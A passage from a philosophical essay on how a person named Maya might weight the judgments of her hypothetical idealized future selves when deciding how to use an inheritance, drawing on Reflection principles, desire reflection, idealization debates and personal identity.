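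She could respond by counting only the judgments that most of the routes agree on. That would make her less dependent on luck, but she would have to decide which routes to include and how many versions of each to count, as she did with equal weights. Or she could accept that several endpoints are legitimate and choose between them, much as Greenie chooses a trustee.

### Drift along a chain

Even a single route can carry a person a long way if it has enough steps. Suppose that each approved step preserves 98 per cent of the previous self's values, and that lost values never return. After *n* steps, the share of the original values that remains is

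0.98ⁿ

After 50 steps this is about 36 per cent, and after 100 steps about 13 per cent. Each self approves a successor who is almost exactly like her, but the first self might be horrified by the last. Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity applies here too. The chain of approvals is continuous, but the direct connections between the first and last selves weaken as the chain gets longer.

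The calculation assumes that every step removes the same proportion of the remaining original values, and that no value is safer than another. This may be too pessimistic. If half of Maya's values are so central that none of her selves would approve a step that affected them, at least half will survive however long the chain becomes. The calculation also treats every lost value as a change for the worse, yet adults have given up much of what they cared about at six, and few regret it. Drift shows that approving each step is not the same as approving the whole change, but it doesn't show that the final self is wrong.

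The same arithmetic applies to errors. If each of 50 approvals independently has a 2 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance that none is mistaken is again about 36 per cent. Later selves may notice and undo some of these mistakes, which is one reason to keep a record of the earlier values and the arguments for changing them. But a mistake that damages a self's judgment makes the next self less likely to notice it.

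### Direct endorsement or a chain?

Drift raises the question of whether the present Maya must endorse a self directly, or whether her endorsement can pass from one self to the next. Trust doesn't always pass from one person to another; it depends on what the first person was trusted to do. A patient may trust her doctor about medicine, and the doctor may trust a financial adviser, but that gives the patient no reason to let the adviser choose her treatment. If she asked the doctor to recommend a specialist, however, she has good reason to listen to the specialist.

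Maya can likewise endorse the one-week self only as a judge of the three options, or also as a judge of whom to consult next. The second kind of endorsement is more plausible when judgments have evidential weight, since someone who has studied the facts for a week is better placed to recognise good judgment about them. The case for direct endorsement is stronger when judgments have constitutive weight. A self far down the chain may share few of the present Maya's values, and if she would reject its attitudes as alien, it is hard to see how they could help make something good for her.

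She could also require both. Each self would have to approve the next, and the present Maya would have to accept the later selves once someone had explained them to her. This would limit drift, but it would rule out any improvement she can't understand. That could be too strict for someone like Giang, who wants to value frivolity before he can see its appeal.

Maya's present self endorses her one-week self, who endorses her ten-year self, but the ten-year self doesn't endorse the thousand-year self. If each self passes on all the weight it receives, the ten-year self decides alone and gives the money to the charity. If only direct endorsement counts, the one-week self decides and also chooses the charity, though by a single point.

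The difference matters more if the selves hand over only part of their weight. Suppose the present Maya keeps 30 per cent and gives 70 per cent to the one-week self. If endorsement passes down the chain, the one-week self splits its share with the ten-year self in the same proportions, keeping 21 per cent of the total (0.7 × 0.3) and giving the ten-year self 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7).

| How endorsement works | Weights, in the order of her four selves | House | Charity | Project |
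|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, direct only | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Full, passed down the chain | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Partial, direct only | 0.3, 0.7, 0, 0 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Partial, passed down the chain | 0.3, 0.21, 0.49, 0 | 5.43 | 7.38 | 0.98 |

With partial endorsement, Maya buys the house if only direct endorsement counts and gives to the charity if endorsement passes down the chain. In either case, even if the ten-year self changed her mind and gave some of her weight to the thousand-year self, the project would win only if she gave more than about 93 per cent of it.

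Adding more thousand-year selves does not change any row of the table, because a hundred selves that nobody endorses have no more weight than one. The counting problem can still arise among selves nearer to the present. If the present Maya endorses two one-week selves who have read the same facts in different orders, she has to decide how to divide the weight between them. And if the ten-year self fully endorsed just one of the thousand-year selves, perhaps because she trusted how it had reached its views, the chain would continue to that self and Maya would fund the project.

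## Treating a better-informed self as an expert adviser

A patient defers to her doctor because the doctor is more likely to be right. The doctor need not resemble her or share her values. A hypothetical self's judgment could carry weight for the same reason, if that self reliably judges what the person should do. Its judgment would count as evidence, so Maya should listen to the self she would be after ten years of reflection only as far as that reflection makes her judgment more accurate. Her endorsement of that self doesn't determine how much weight it deserves either, because she could endorse a self with poor judgment or reject one with excellent judgment.

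### The Reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for deferring to one's own later beliefs. It concerns credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If P₀ gives a person's credences now and P₁ gives her credences at some later time, the Reflection principle requires, for any claim A, that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

A person's credence in a claim A, on the supposition that she will later have credence x in A, should be x. Someone who is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday should be 70 per cent confident today. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 60 or 70 per cent confident, she should be 65 per cent confident now.

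Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks this rule. Briggs (2009) sets out the bets in *Distorted Reflection*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she will become 80 per cent confident of A, but her current confidence in A, on the supposition that she does, is only 50 per cent. The bookmaker pays her 50 cents for a ticket that obliges her to pay him $1 if A is true, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her confidence reaches 80 per cent. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, making 30 cents. He also bets her 15 cents, at even odds, that her confidence won't reach 80 per cent, so he ends up 15 cents ahead whether or not it does.

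### When a later belief is a poor guide

Despite this argument, *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* notes that most philosophers find the unrestricted principle implausible. Briggs collects several kinds of counterexample. In one, a drug makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it shouldn't conclude that she can probably fly. In another, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this meal. She will then put the chance that she had spaghetti tonight at 10 per cent, because she eats it one night in ten, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating it. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens.

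The usual repair is to defer only to a later self who will be better informed and no less rational. Pettigrew's version applies when a person knows that her later credences will be rational and that she will reach them from her present ones by a rational process. Briggs requires her to be certain that whatever she learns will be true and that she will respond to it by conditionalization. To conditionalize is to make her new credence in a claim equal to the credence she already had in it on the supposition of what she has now learned. Given these conditions and a few idealizing assumptions, Reflection follows from the laws of probability.

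The woman who expects to take the drug can still lose money on the bookmaker's bets. Briggs argues that these losses reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. The woman suspects that her beliefs will go wrong, and she may have good evidence for this.

Hardly anyone can be certain that she will always respond properly to true evidence, so Briggs adds a correction for expected bias:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − Dₓ

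Here Dₓ is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of x to exceed what her evidence will support. Suppose a magician called Persi will announce how a fair coin landed. There is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 10 per cent chance that he is guessing, but he is so persuasive that his audience will be certain he is right. If he announces heads, the chance of heads is 95 per cent, since half of his guesses are correct. The bias is therefore 0.05, and a listener who supposes that she will become certain of heads should now be 95 per cent confident of it. In the drug case, the correction removes the drug's whole effect, so the person's credence that she can fly stays where it was.

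A biased adviser can therefore still be very useful if we can correct for the bias, as we can with a clock that always runs five minutes fast. Errors that are equally likely in either direction need no correction. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but overrates it as much as he underrates it. His later credences are right on average, so he satisfies Reflection without being infallible.

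Another of Briggs's cases is closer to Maya's. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, meaning roughly that they think people can choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. She should defer to the graduate she would become if the university would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, but not if it would ruin her standards of evidence. If it would do some of both, she should defer in part. Ten years of moral philosophy could affect Maya in any of these ways, and she can't find out which by asking the ten-year self, who would probably approve of her education in every case.

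A later self is not always the better expert, even when nobody has tampered with her judgment. A woman eating dinner knows more about her meal than she will after she has forgotten it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, supplements van Fraassen's reflection principle with a backward-looking one that covers forgetting and other changes for the worse.

### From beliefs to desires

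Maya's selves disagree about what to do with her money, so a rule for beliefs is of limited use to her unless something similar holds for desires. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes such a rule. He starts from the idea that rational people don't make choices they can already tell they will regret. Desire Reflection requires that the desirability of an option now should equal its expected desirability later:

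Des₀(X) = E₀[Des₁(X)]

The rule allows tastes to change. A man may prefer bananas today and know that he will prefer oranges tomorrow. But the rule forbids him to prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning he will prefer an orange for that same lunch.

One of Arntzenius's two arguments is that anyone who breaks the rule can lose money by paying to switch and then paying to switch back, as Ahmed's Alice does. Alice might see this coming and refuse the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable switches deeply worrying.

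His other argument concerns a friend who has the same utilities as you and started with the same beliefs, but has since learned something relevant. The friend can't tell you what it is, but can advise you how to act. You should surely take the advice, and if so, you should also listen to a future self who differs from you only in having learned more. This supports a narrower rule, Weak Desire Reflection, under which new evidence alone should never foreseeably change what a person wants. The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that the rule for desires follows from the rule for beliefs when the only changes are rational responses to new information.

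The weak rule doesn't apply to Fernando, who expects to care less about charity by the time he retires, because the retired Fernando will have different utilities as well as more information. But the rule may apply to the one-week Maya. Suppose Maya knows that a week with the facts would lower her rating of the house from 9 to 6 and raise her rating of the charity from 5 to 7, and that new information would be the only cause. Then she should give to the charity today, even though she hasn't learned those facts yet.

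Briggs considers a scientist who believes she has made a great discovery but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs, with good reason, within three months. Briggs thinks that if the scientist expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for it to arrive.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work. This reasoning seems sensible here, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use it to argue that she should have a baby, since once she has the child she will love it and be glad that it exists. The parents of a deaf baby could use it to argue against a cochlear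 implant, on the grounds that they will love the deaf adult their child becomes and won't wish for someone different.

Harman thinks that the teenager and the parents reason badly, although their later preferences would be reasonable and would not depend on misleading evidence. A principle close to Desire Reflection seems to support their reasoning: if a person reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer something later, and that she will be in no worse position to know the facts or evaluate them, then she should prefer it now. Harman argues that this principle is false. The teenage mother can admit that things would have gone much better if she had waited, and still not wish that she had, because she loves her child. Before she conceives, that child does not exist for her to love, so she does not have this reason to prefer conceiving now, even if she can predict exactly how she will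 feel.

A better-informed believer can serve as an authority for a less informed one because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth of a given claim stays the same. Desires differ because what it is reasonable to prefer can change when a person comes to love someone, even if she has learned nothing that bears on which option was better.

The example of the deaf child is more controversial. Harman believes that deafness limits a person's life in ways that deaf culture does not outweigh, and some deaf advocates reject the implication that their lives are worse. But her objection to the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving their baby deaf.

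The teenager's later gladness can't show that she must conceive now, because if she waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman agrees, but points out that this doesn't fully explain her mistake. The teenager could still claim that both choices are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not reasonable. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children and whose whole family would be considerably worse off with a fifth. If Mary has the child anyway, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel only the milder satisfaction of having been prudent, so the worse choice would make her gladder. The same problem affects any weighted sum that treats the strength of a later self's preference as a measure of how good an option is.

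Later gladness can still be useful evidence. In the case of the paper, working is the better choice, which explains both why Harman should do it and why she will be glad she did. She thinks this is typical. But later gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable, or if it would come from misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The same problem can affect other people's testimony. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can rely on parents' reports even if she can't imagine parenthood, but considers the objection that parents' gladness that their children exist makes those reports unreliable.

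By this test, the judgments of some hypothetical selves are better evidence than those of actual future selves. An older Maya who had bought the house and raised a family there would probably be glad, partly because she was attached to the life that followed. The ten-year self in the table has lived with none of the three choices, so that kind of attachment can't explain why she rates the charity at 9. She may have other attachments, such as loyalty to a theory she has spent ten years defending.

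Harman considers the objection that her cases refute the principle only where love is involved. She replies that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. That seems too quick, because Arntzenius's informed friend, who has learned something without coming to love anyone new, gives us an independent reason to accept one. Harman's argument therefore does not refute Weak Desire Reflection, but it does show that the principle can't be extended to every later self who is reasonable and well informed.

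### Two faults in the reasoning

Pettigrew finds two different faults in this way of deciding, and he thinks they affect even ordinary choices such as going for a run instead of watching a film. First, it leaves out what the person wants now. Second, it has the person consider whether, after the run, they will prefer having run to having watched the film. Pettigrew thinks they should instead compare how much they would value the run after running with how much they would value the film after watching it.

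He illustrates the second fault with two imaginary pills. Pill A makes him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. He can have pill A followed by the sorbet, or pill B followed by the ice cream. Whichever pill he takes, he will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. If he went by that later preference, he would choose pill B and eat something he hates, when he should obviously take pill A and enjoy the sorbet.

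The first fault explains the case of Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She will love whichever child she has, and Pettigrew assumes that she will value either outcome equally once it has happened, so her present preference for a child without the illness decides the choice.

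Pettigrew and Harman agree that a woman in Deborah's position should wait, but for different reasons. On Pettigrew's method, nothing would break the tie if Deborah had no preference now. Harman could still say that waiting is better, whatever she prefers. They disagree about the run partly because Pettigrew adds up how much each self values each outcome, while Harman treats later gladness as a sign of which choice is better. Someone who wants expert advice from a later self has to ask, as Harman does, whether that self's gladness is evidence that the choice was better. Pettigrew's pill example is a useful warning for that person too, since a preference for one dessert over the other is poor evidence about which menu to order.

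### What could the expert be right about?

People recognise experts by their record. A weather forecaster is reliable if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. This test works because the rain doesn't depend on the forecast. But subjectivists think that desires make things good for a person. They therefore seem to have no independent truth against which to check a hypothetical self's record, and so no basis for calling one self more expert than another.

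David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) turns this into a challenge to idealization in general. As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch compares idealizing a person to improving a watch. Charging the watch's battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on its reading. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is unclear why anyone should improve them before relying on them.

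Subjectivists could answer that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch replies that a theory needs further support, since many theories could fit the same results. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine their options more fully before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are tracking values that exist independently of them. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly revises the ordinary understanding of value is better placed to appeal to this practice. Sobel considers this a large concession, because many leading subjectivists presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

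Sobel himself replies that the idealized self has an independent truth to know, namely what each option would be like. Once she knows that, her own liking determines what is good for her, as in his example of tasting ice cream. He adds that someone rigging a theory to produce particular answers would be unlikely to choose an idealization whose verdicts are so hard to discover. Relying on informed desires also doesn't alienate people from what is good for them. Travellers happily ask locals which restaurants are good, and they don't think of the preferences they would form with the locals' knowledge as alien.

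Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how much its roles in a subjectivist theory can differ. Sobel's reply does seem to justify one role, in which a subjectivist defers to a self who knows better what owning a house would involve or what a malaria charity does. But the reply gives that self no special authority about how much to care about those things. The ten-year Maya rates the house three points lower than the one-week Maya does. On Sobel's account, her rating deserves more weight if it is lower because she has a more accurate picture of life in the house, but not if she has the same picture and cares less about comfort.

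More experience can even make a self a worse judge of what an option would be like, a problem Sobel had earlier raised for theories that require full information. Someone who has experienced many first kisses can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, a Maya who has lived for a thousand years might have lost any sense of what a home means to someone who expects to live in it for forty years.

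People who believe in objective value can treat the later self as an expert in a more ordinary sense, as someone who might know more about what things are worth. Pettigrew describes a view on which a person's values are her best estimates of how valuable things really are. Effie, who is twenty, is considering joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is objectively worth 9 or 1, so she rates it at 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other, and will rate it at 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these two ratings are equally likely, and their average matches her current rating of 5, so she satisfies Desire Reflection.

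A person who expects a later self to be rational still needs some evidence that its judgment will be better than their own before treating it as an expert. Fernando's partner, Franklin, wants a tenth of his pension to go to health charities. He expects to prefer education charities by retirement, and he thinks that both preferences, and the change from one to the other, are rational. Under Pettigrew's repaired version of Reflection, Franklin should adopt the later preference now, but Pettigrew doubts that he has to. Franklin has no reason to think that his older self will have discovered anything about the two kinds of charity.

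Believing in objective value doesn't give a hypothetical self a track record either, since a self who never exists has never made a judgment. Maya can only examine the process that would create that self. She might know from experience that her decisions turn out better when she has spent a week studying the facts. She could learn something about ten years of reflection from people who have tried it, though it would be hard to tell whether they had become wiser or just more confident. Nobody has tried a thousand years of enhanced reflection. She would also have to predict what each self would conclude, which adds more errors.

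### Weights that rise and then fall

If Maya were certain that her ten-year self knew everything her earlier selves know and reasoned at least as well, she should adopt that self's ratings and give the earlier ones no weight, just as a doctor drops a first guess once the test results are in. Dividing the weight makes sense when she doesn't know which self to trust. Each self's share can represent the probability that it is the best guide.

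Suppose Maya thinks reliability doubles with each stage of reflection, so she gives her present, one-week and ten-year selves weights of 1, 2 and 4. If this continued, her thousand-year self would have a weight of 8. But she also thinks such a long and strange process has probably gone wrong somewhere, so she lowers that weight to 1.

| Weights, in the order of her four selves | House | Charity | Project |
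|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 33 | 79 | 88 |
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 33 | 58 | 18 |

With the reduced weight, the four weights sum to 8 and the weighted averages are about 4.1 for the house, 7.3 for the charity and 2.3 for the project, so Maya gives to the charity. If she had let reliability keep doubling, she would have funded the project. With the other three weights unchanged, the project wins once the thousand-year self's weight exceeds about 6.7, or 49 per cent of the total.

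Under this rule, a future self's distance in time affects its weight only by affecting its reliability. Here the weights rise from the present self to the ten-year self and then fall. In another case they could rise throughout, or rise and fall several times, since a self damaged by bad company after two years might recover by the tenth.

Maya might instead suspect that the thousand-year self is biased, perhaps because centuries of abstract thought make people overrate ambitious projects. She could then correct its rating, as Briggs corrects a later credence, and leave its weight at 8. The charity would win if she lowered the self's rating of the project from 10 to below about 8.9. Correcting the rating is better than cutting the weight if she can estimate the bias. If she suspects an error but has no idea of its size or direction, she can only give the self less weight.

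She could also use different weights for different options, because a self can judge some options better than others. The present Maya may know best what a house would mean to her. If the weights for the house alone were 4, 2, 1 and 1, it would score 51/8, or about 6.4. That is much closer to the charity's 7.3, but Maya would still give the money away.

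## Whether a remote idealized self is still the same person

Someone who consults hypothetical selves only for their expertise doesn't need to know whether they are the same person as her, because good advice is just as useful from a stranger. The other weighting rules are harder to separate from this question. People who discount remote selves often hold that a self with few of Maya's memories and values is less truly Maya. Brink thinks every part of Maya's life is equally hers, and Horne thinks no ideal self is more Maya than another. Someone who relies on endorsement can say that identity doesn't matter, since Maya may trust whomever she likes.

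Identity seems to matter in ordinary prudence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) gives the example of a person's special concern for one particular future person, which is hard to explain without saying that the future person is her. But the thousand-year Maya will never exist, so nobody needs to provide for her. If being Maya gives her some authority over the actual Maya, the reason must be something other than prudential concern.

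### Can one viewpoint take in every life?

A fully idealized Maya would have to know what each of her possible lives would be like. Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that no single viewpoint can take in all of them. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper illustrates the problem with two choices. A person deciding between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she eats. A person choosing between a life of caring closely about other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. She needs those sensibilities to appreciate the caring life fully, but must lack them to appreciate the insensitive life as an insensitive person would. An adviser who could appreciate both lives in this way would have to change so completely between them that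 she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

A theory could try to avoid this by asking the adviser to know less, but Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how hard it is to decide where to stop idealizing. Cathy's only reason for not wanting a cat is her false belief that she is allergic, so it seems we should correct false beliefs. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so we should supply missing information too. Someone else would love opera, but only after hearing some and perhaps studying music. And a man too shy to enjoy performing comedy might find it immensely rewarding if he overcame his shyness. Once the adviser can have different character traits, we have to decide which traits are the right ones, which requires already knowing what is good for the person. The adviser would therefore have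 to consider every option from the perspective of each person she could become.

Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one leads to serious difficulties. He also points out that her argument applies only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. It would not apply to a theory that required her to know as much as she can. Such a theory could still use the judgments of the ten-year Maya, who has ordinary human abilities, but probably not those of the enhanced thousand-year Maya.

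### Living the lives one at a time

An adviser who can't appreciate two lives at once might still live one and then the other. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considered two ways to arrange this and argued that neither works.

In the serial version, the adviser remembers her earlier lives while living later ones, and these memories distort her experience. The philosopher Stephen Campbell, who later tried to repair the idea, gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination. If the adviser lives through 1963 repeatedly, the news can shock her only the first time. The amnesia version prevents this by wiping her memory before each life and restoring all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life can be very different from living it, particularly for someone whose outlook has changed. In a LessWrong post on ideal advisers, crazy88 and a co-author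 describe Sobel's further worry that the process might drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane might leave no suitable adviser, because anyone enough like Maya to speak for her might go mad.

Suppose Maya's adviser lives one life in the house and another as a malaria nurse, and rates each at 9 while she is living it. When her memories return, she may have the nurse's outlook and rate the life in the house at only 4. If we ignored this later rating and used the two 9s, we would need a common scale to compare ratings from different outlooks, which is the problem that having one adviser was meant to avoid.

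Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* surveys several replies. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser could judge a life flawlessly from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Campbell would have the adviser compare the lives two at a time and give points to the winners, and he accepted that the ranking would be rough. People know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry even though they can't taste both at once. But Campbell's adviser only reports which life felt more satisfying, and two advisers could agree about how every life felt and still disagree about what Maya should do with her money.

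Gwern replies that Sobel assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes. If she can make some mistakes, she doesn't need complete information. Similarly, crazy88 and the co-author point out that a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding it only has to be accurate enough to be useful. This is convincing if the adviser's judgment has evidential weight, but if it has constitutive weight, there is no independent answer for her to approximate. One of Gwern's readers suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we should accept that the two lives are incomparable. That would leave Maya without advice in some cases, but it isn't obvious that one of any two lives must be better for her.

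Another solution is to use several advisers instead of one. crazy88 and the co-author, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggest simulating versions of a person that have developed along different paths and letting them vote and trade. Each version then has to live only one life. They concede that no version could compare all the lives, and that choosing versions at random might leave the vote to insane ones. This approach also needs a rule for how much each version counts. If Rosati and Sobel are right, a theory can't avoid that problem by giving all the weight to one self who knows what every life is like.

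### The galaxy-sized self

If a fully informed adviser is possible after all, Carlsmith guesses that it would be more like a god than a well-travelled human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something he has no concept for. The galaxy-sized self warily compares it to happiness, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the self says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but the galaxy-sized self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

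By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with his idealized self if he went through the process that produced it. He tests whether this gives that self any authority by asking what an ant would value if it had full information. We can imagine adding intelligence to an ant or a dog until it had a godlike mind. But it would be strange for someone deciding whether to put down her dog Fido to defer to such a mind just because it had once been Fido. Carlsmith admits this is more a hazy worry than a precise objection.

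We can make the worry more precise by separating what the former Fido knows from what it wants. It might know that Fido's pain will pass within a week, and the owner should listen to that. But a good enough vet could tell her the same thing, so the former Fido's origin adds little, except perhaps a memory of how the pain felt. It might also have come to love number theory and wish that Fido's life contained some. Although that wish came from a process that began with Fido, it gives nobody a reason to teach him arithmetic. So a self's judgment can have evidential weight even if the self didn't develop from the person it advises, and developing from her isn't enough to give its judgment constitutive weight.

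A defender of idealization could reply that Maya, unlike Fido, can wonder whether she is wrong about what matters and want to know what she would think after more reflection. This difference seems important, but relying on it makes the remote self's authority depend on what Maya asks for, which supports the endorsement rule rather than the idea that origin is enough.

Babies are a harder case, because a baby can't ask for anything, yet parents sensibly consider what the adult will want. But that adult will probably exist and live with the results. If a baby were certain to die within a year, the wishes of the adult it would otherwise have become would seem far less important, even though growing up is a much less drastic change than acquiring a galaxy-sized brain.

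### Why consult a version of oneself?

Identity might matter because it gives the ideal self a reason to care about the actual person. Railton's theory explains a person's good in terms of what their ideal self would want them to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares this to John wanting his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish serves his own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. An ideal self's wishes for the actual person could be just as self-serving. Shemmer thinks it matters that the two are the same person mainly because we hope that people will have some goodwill towards other versions of themselves. We can't simply add that the ideal self is benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was meant to explain a person's good.

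Even if the adviser is the same person, she may not wish her actual self well. Sobel also objects that an adviser used to her own perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might view her own life after an accident that caused severe brain damage. Thinking of Maya as herself could make the adviser more likely to reach this judgment, because she might see Maya's limited life as a terrible loss but a stranger's as an ordinary human life.

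Shemmer proposes a limit on what an ideal self may advise. Someone the actual person reasonably trusts must be able, at least in principle, to see why she should accept the advice. Shemmer imagines an ideal self who converts to a religion when his information permits this but doesn't require it. The actual person can reasonably decline to follow him. Maya's case could meet the condition even if she didn't understand the project herself, as long as someone she had good reason to trust could see why she should fund it. Her ten-year self could be that person, but rates the project at only 2.

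### Branches that never meet

Suppose one thousand-year Maya began her reflection with physics and another began with religion. Both histories start from the present Maya, and at most one could happen. Hedden's machine creates a puzzle about identity because it makes one copy of a woman in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco, and the copies are plainly two people. Alternative histories don't create this puzzle, since the same Aneri could join the police or take the conservation job, and either life would be hers. Both thousand-year selves can therefore be Maya, even if they would despise each other, and the fact that both are Maya gives her no reason to favour one.

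The answer is less clear for an ideal self with no history. Railton's A+ exists at the same moment as A, and the theory doesn't explain how he acquired his knowledge. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that a person would need major psychological changes to know everything, and that many different changes might be enough. If identity depends on a continuous history, we can't tell whether A+ is A until someone specifies the history that connects them.

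Parfit's account suggests that the discounter and the neutralist may disagree partly because they mean different things by "the same person". He held that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but has degrees in its nature. Maya's hypothetical selves can all be Maya while differing greatly in how closely their memories and values are tied to hers. They can differ even more from one another. If the physicist and the religious Maya each keep 40 per cent of her present values, and chance determines which ones, they will on average share only 16 per cent of those values (0.4 × 0.4). Unless they have acquired new values in common, each is closer to the present Maya than to the other.

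Parfit set bodies aside as morally trivial. Animalists believe that each of us is a human animal, and that Maya exists for as long as that animal does, whatever happens to her mind. On this view, she would still be Maya if someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, but a computer simulation of her reflecting for a thousand years would not be Maya, even if it started with all her memories and values, because it would not be an animal. Yet the simulation seems a much better guide to what she should do than the brainwashed Maya. Animalists can agree with this, since Eric Olson, who defended the view in *The Human Animal* (1997), accepted that our practical concerns might not follow identity.

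In a 1989 reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard argued that people have to treat themselves as unified in order to act. Maya has only one body, so she must settle on one course of action even when her desires conflict. Most of her plans take time, so she also has to count on her later self to carry them out. This gives her a practical reason to identify with her actual future self, but not with a thousand-year self who will never finish anything she starts. Korsgaard also uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which a person values herself, such as being a parent or a citizen. The ten-year Maya may still value herself as a friend or a daughter. If the thousand-year self finds such roles meaningless, she doesn't share Maya's identity in this sense either.

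The philosopher Marya Schechtman distinguishes whether someone is still the same person from which actions, experiences and traits are truly hers. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she answered the second question by arguing that people make experiences their own by fitting them into an intelligible story of their lives. The interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* discusses her later comparison of identity to a piece of music, which unfolds over time. On this picture, hypothetical selves are alternative continuations of the same opening. Several musicians have completed Mozart's unfinished Requiem, for example, and some completions fit the opening better than others. The ten-year Maya may likewise continue Maya's story better than the thousand-year Maya, although this partly depends on who is telling the story.

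Noggle builds on Schechtman's distinction, saying that a change preserves a person's integrity if it keeps the concerns that make her the particular person she is. He says he could in principle become a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, but neither change would preserve his integrity. He thinks we should judge what is good for someone from a standpoint she could occupy without losing her integrity. He pictures a mind as a web in which some beliefs and desires are much closer to the centre than others. Maya could learn what the house costs to maintain, and even stop wanting it, without any change near the centre.

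Noggle's account suggests a cut-off rather than a gradual discount. If only the thousand-year self is past the cut-off and the other three count equally, the house averages 6, the charity 7 and the project about 0.7, so Maya gives to the charity. If the ten-year self is also past it, the house averages 7.5 and the charity 6, so she buys the house. Her choice depends on whether ten years of reflection would change something central to her, which may be hard to judge because people often don't know what is central to them until they are about to lose it.

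The cut-off also has the awkward consequence that a committed neo-Nazi's tolerant self would have no say in what is good for him. Noggle accepts that a person might change her deepest concerns after learning what an ideal self would want, but he regards this as mostly a decision about who to be. Rosati complained that full-information theories handle such decisions badly because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that her ideals are part of her motives. On that view, a neo-Nazi who sometimes wishes he were less hateful has some reason to listen to his tolerant self, but the reply doesn't help one who never wishes this.

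### Weights without identity

If identity isn't what matters, the case for discounting survives, because Parfit based it on connectedness. But then it is unclear why only versions of Maya should count. Suppose her friend Lena rates the house at 8, the charity at 6 and the project at 0. Lena's ratings differ from Maya's by 2 points in total, while the one-week Maya's differ by 5. If similar values were enough, Lena would have more say over the inheritance than any of Maya's hypothetical selves. That is hard to accept if weight is constitutive, since Lena's preferences don't help make anything good for Maya. A discounter can add that a self's values must also have developed from Maya's own. Fido's case shows that this history isn't enough by itself, and Lena's shows the same of similar values, but requiring both is more plausible than requiring either alone.

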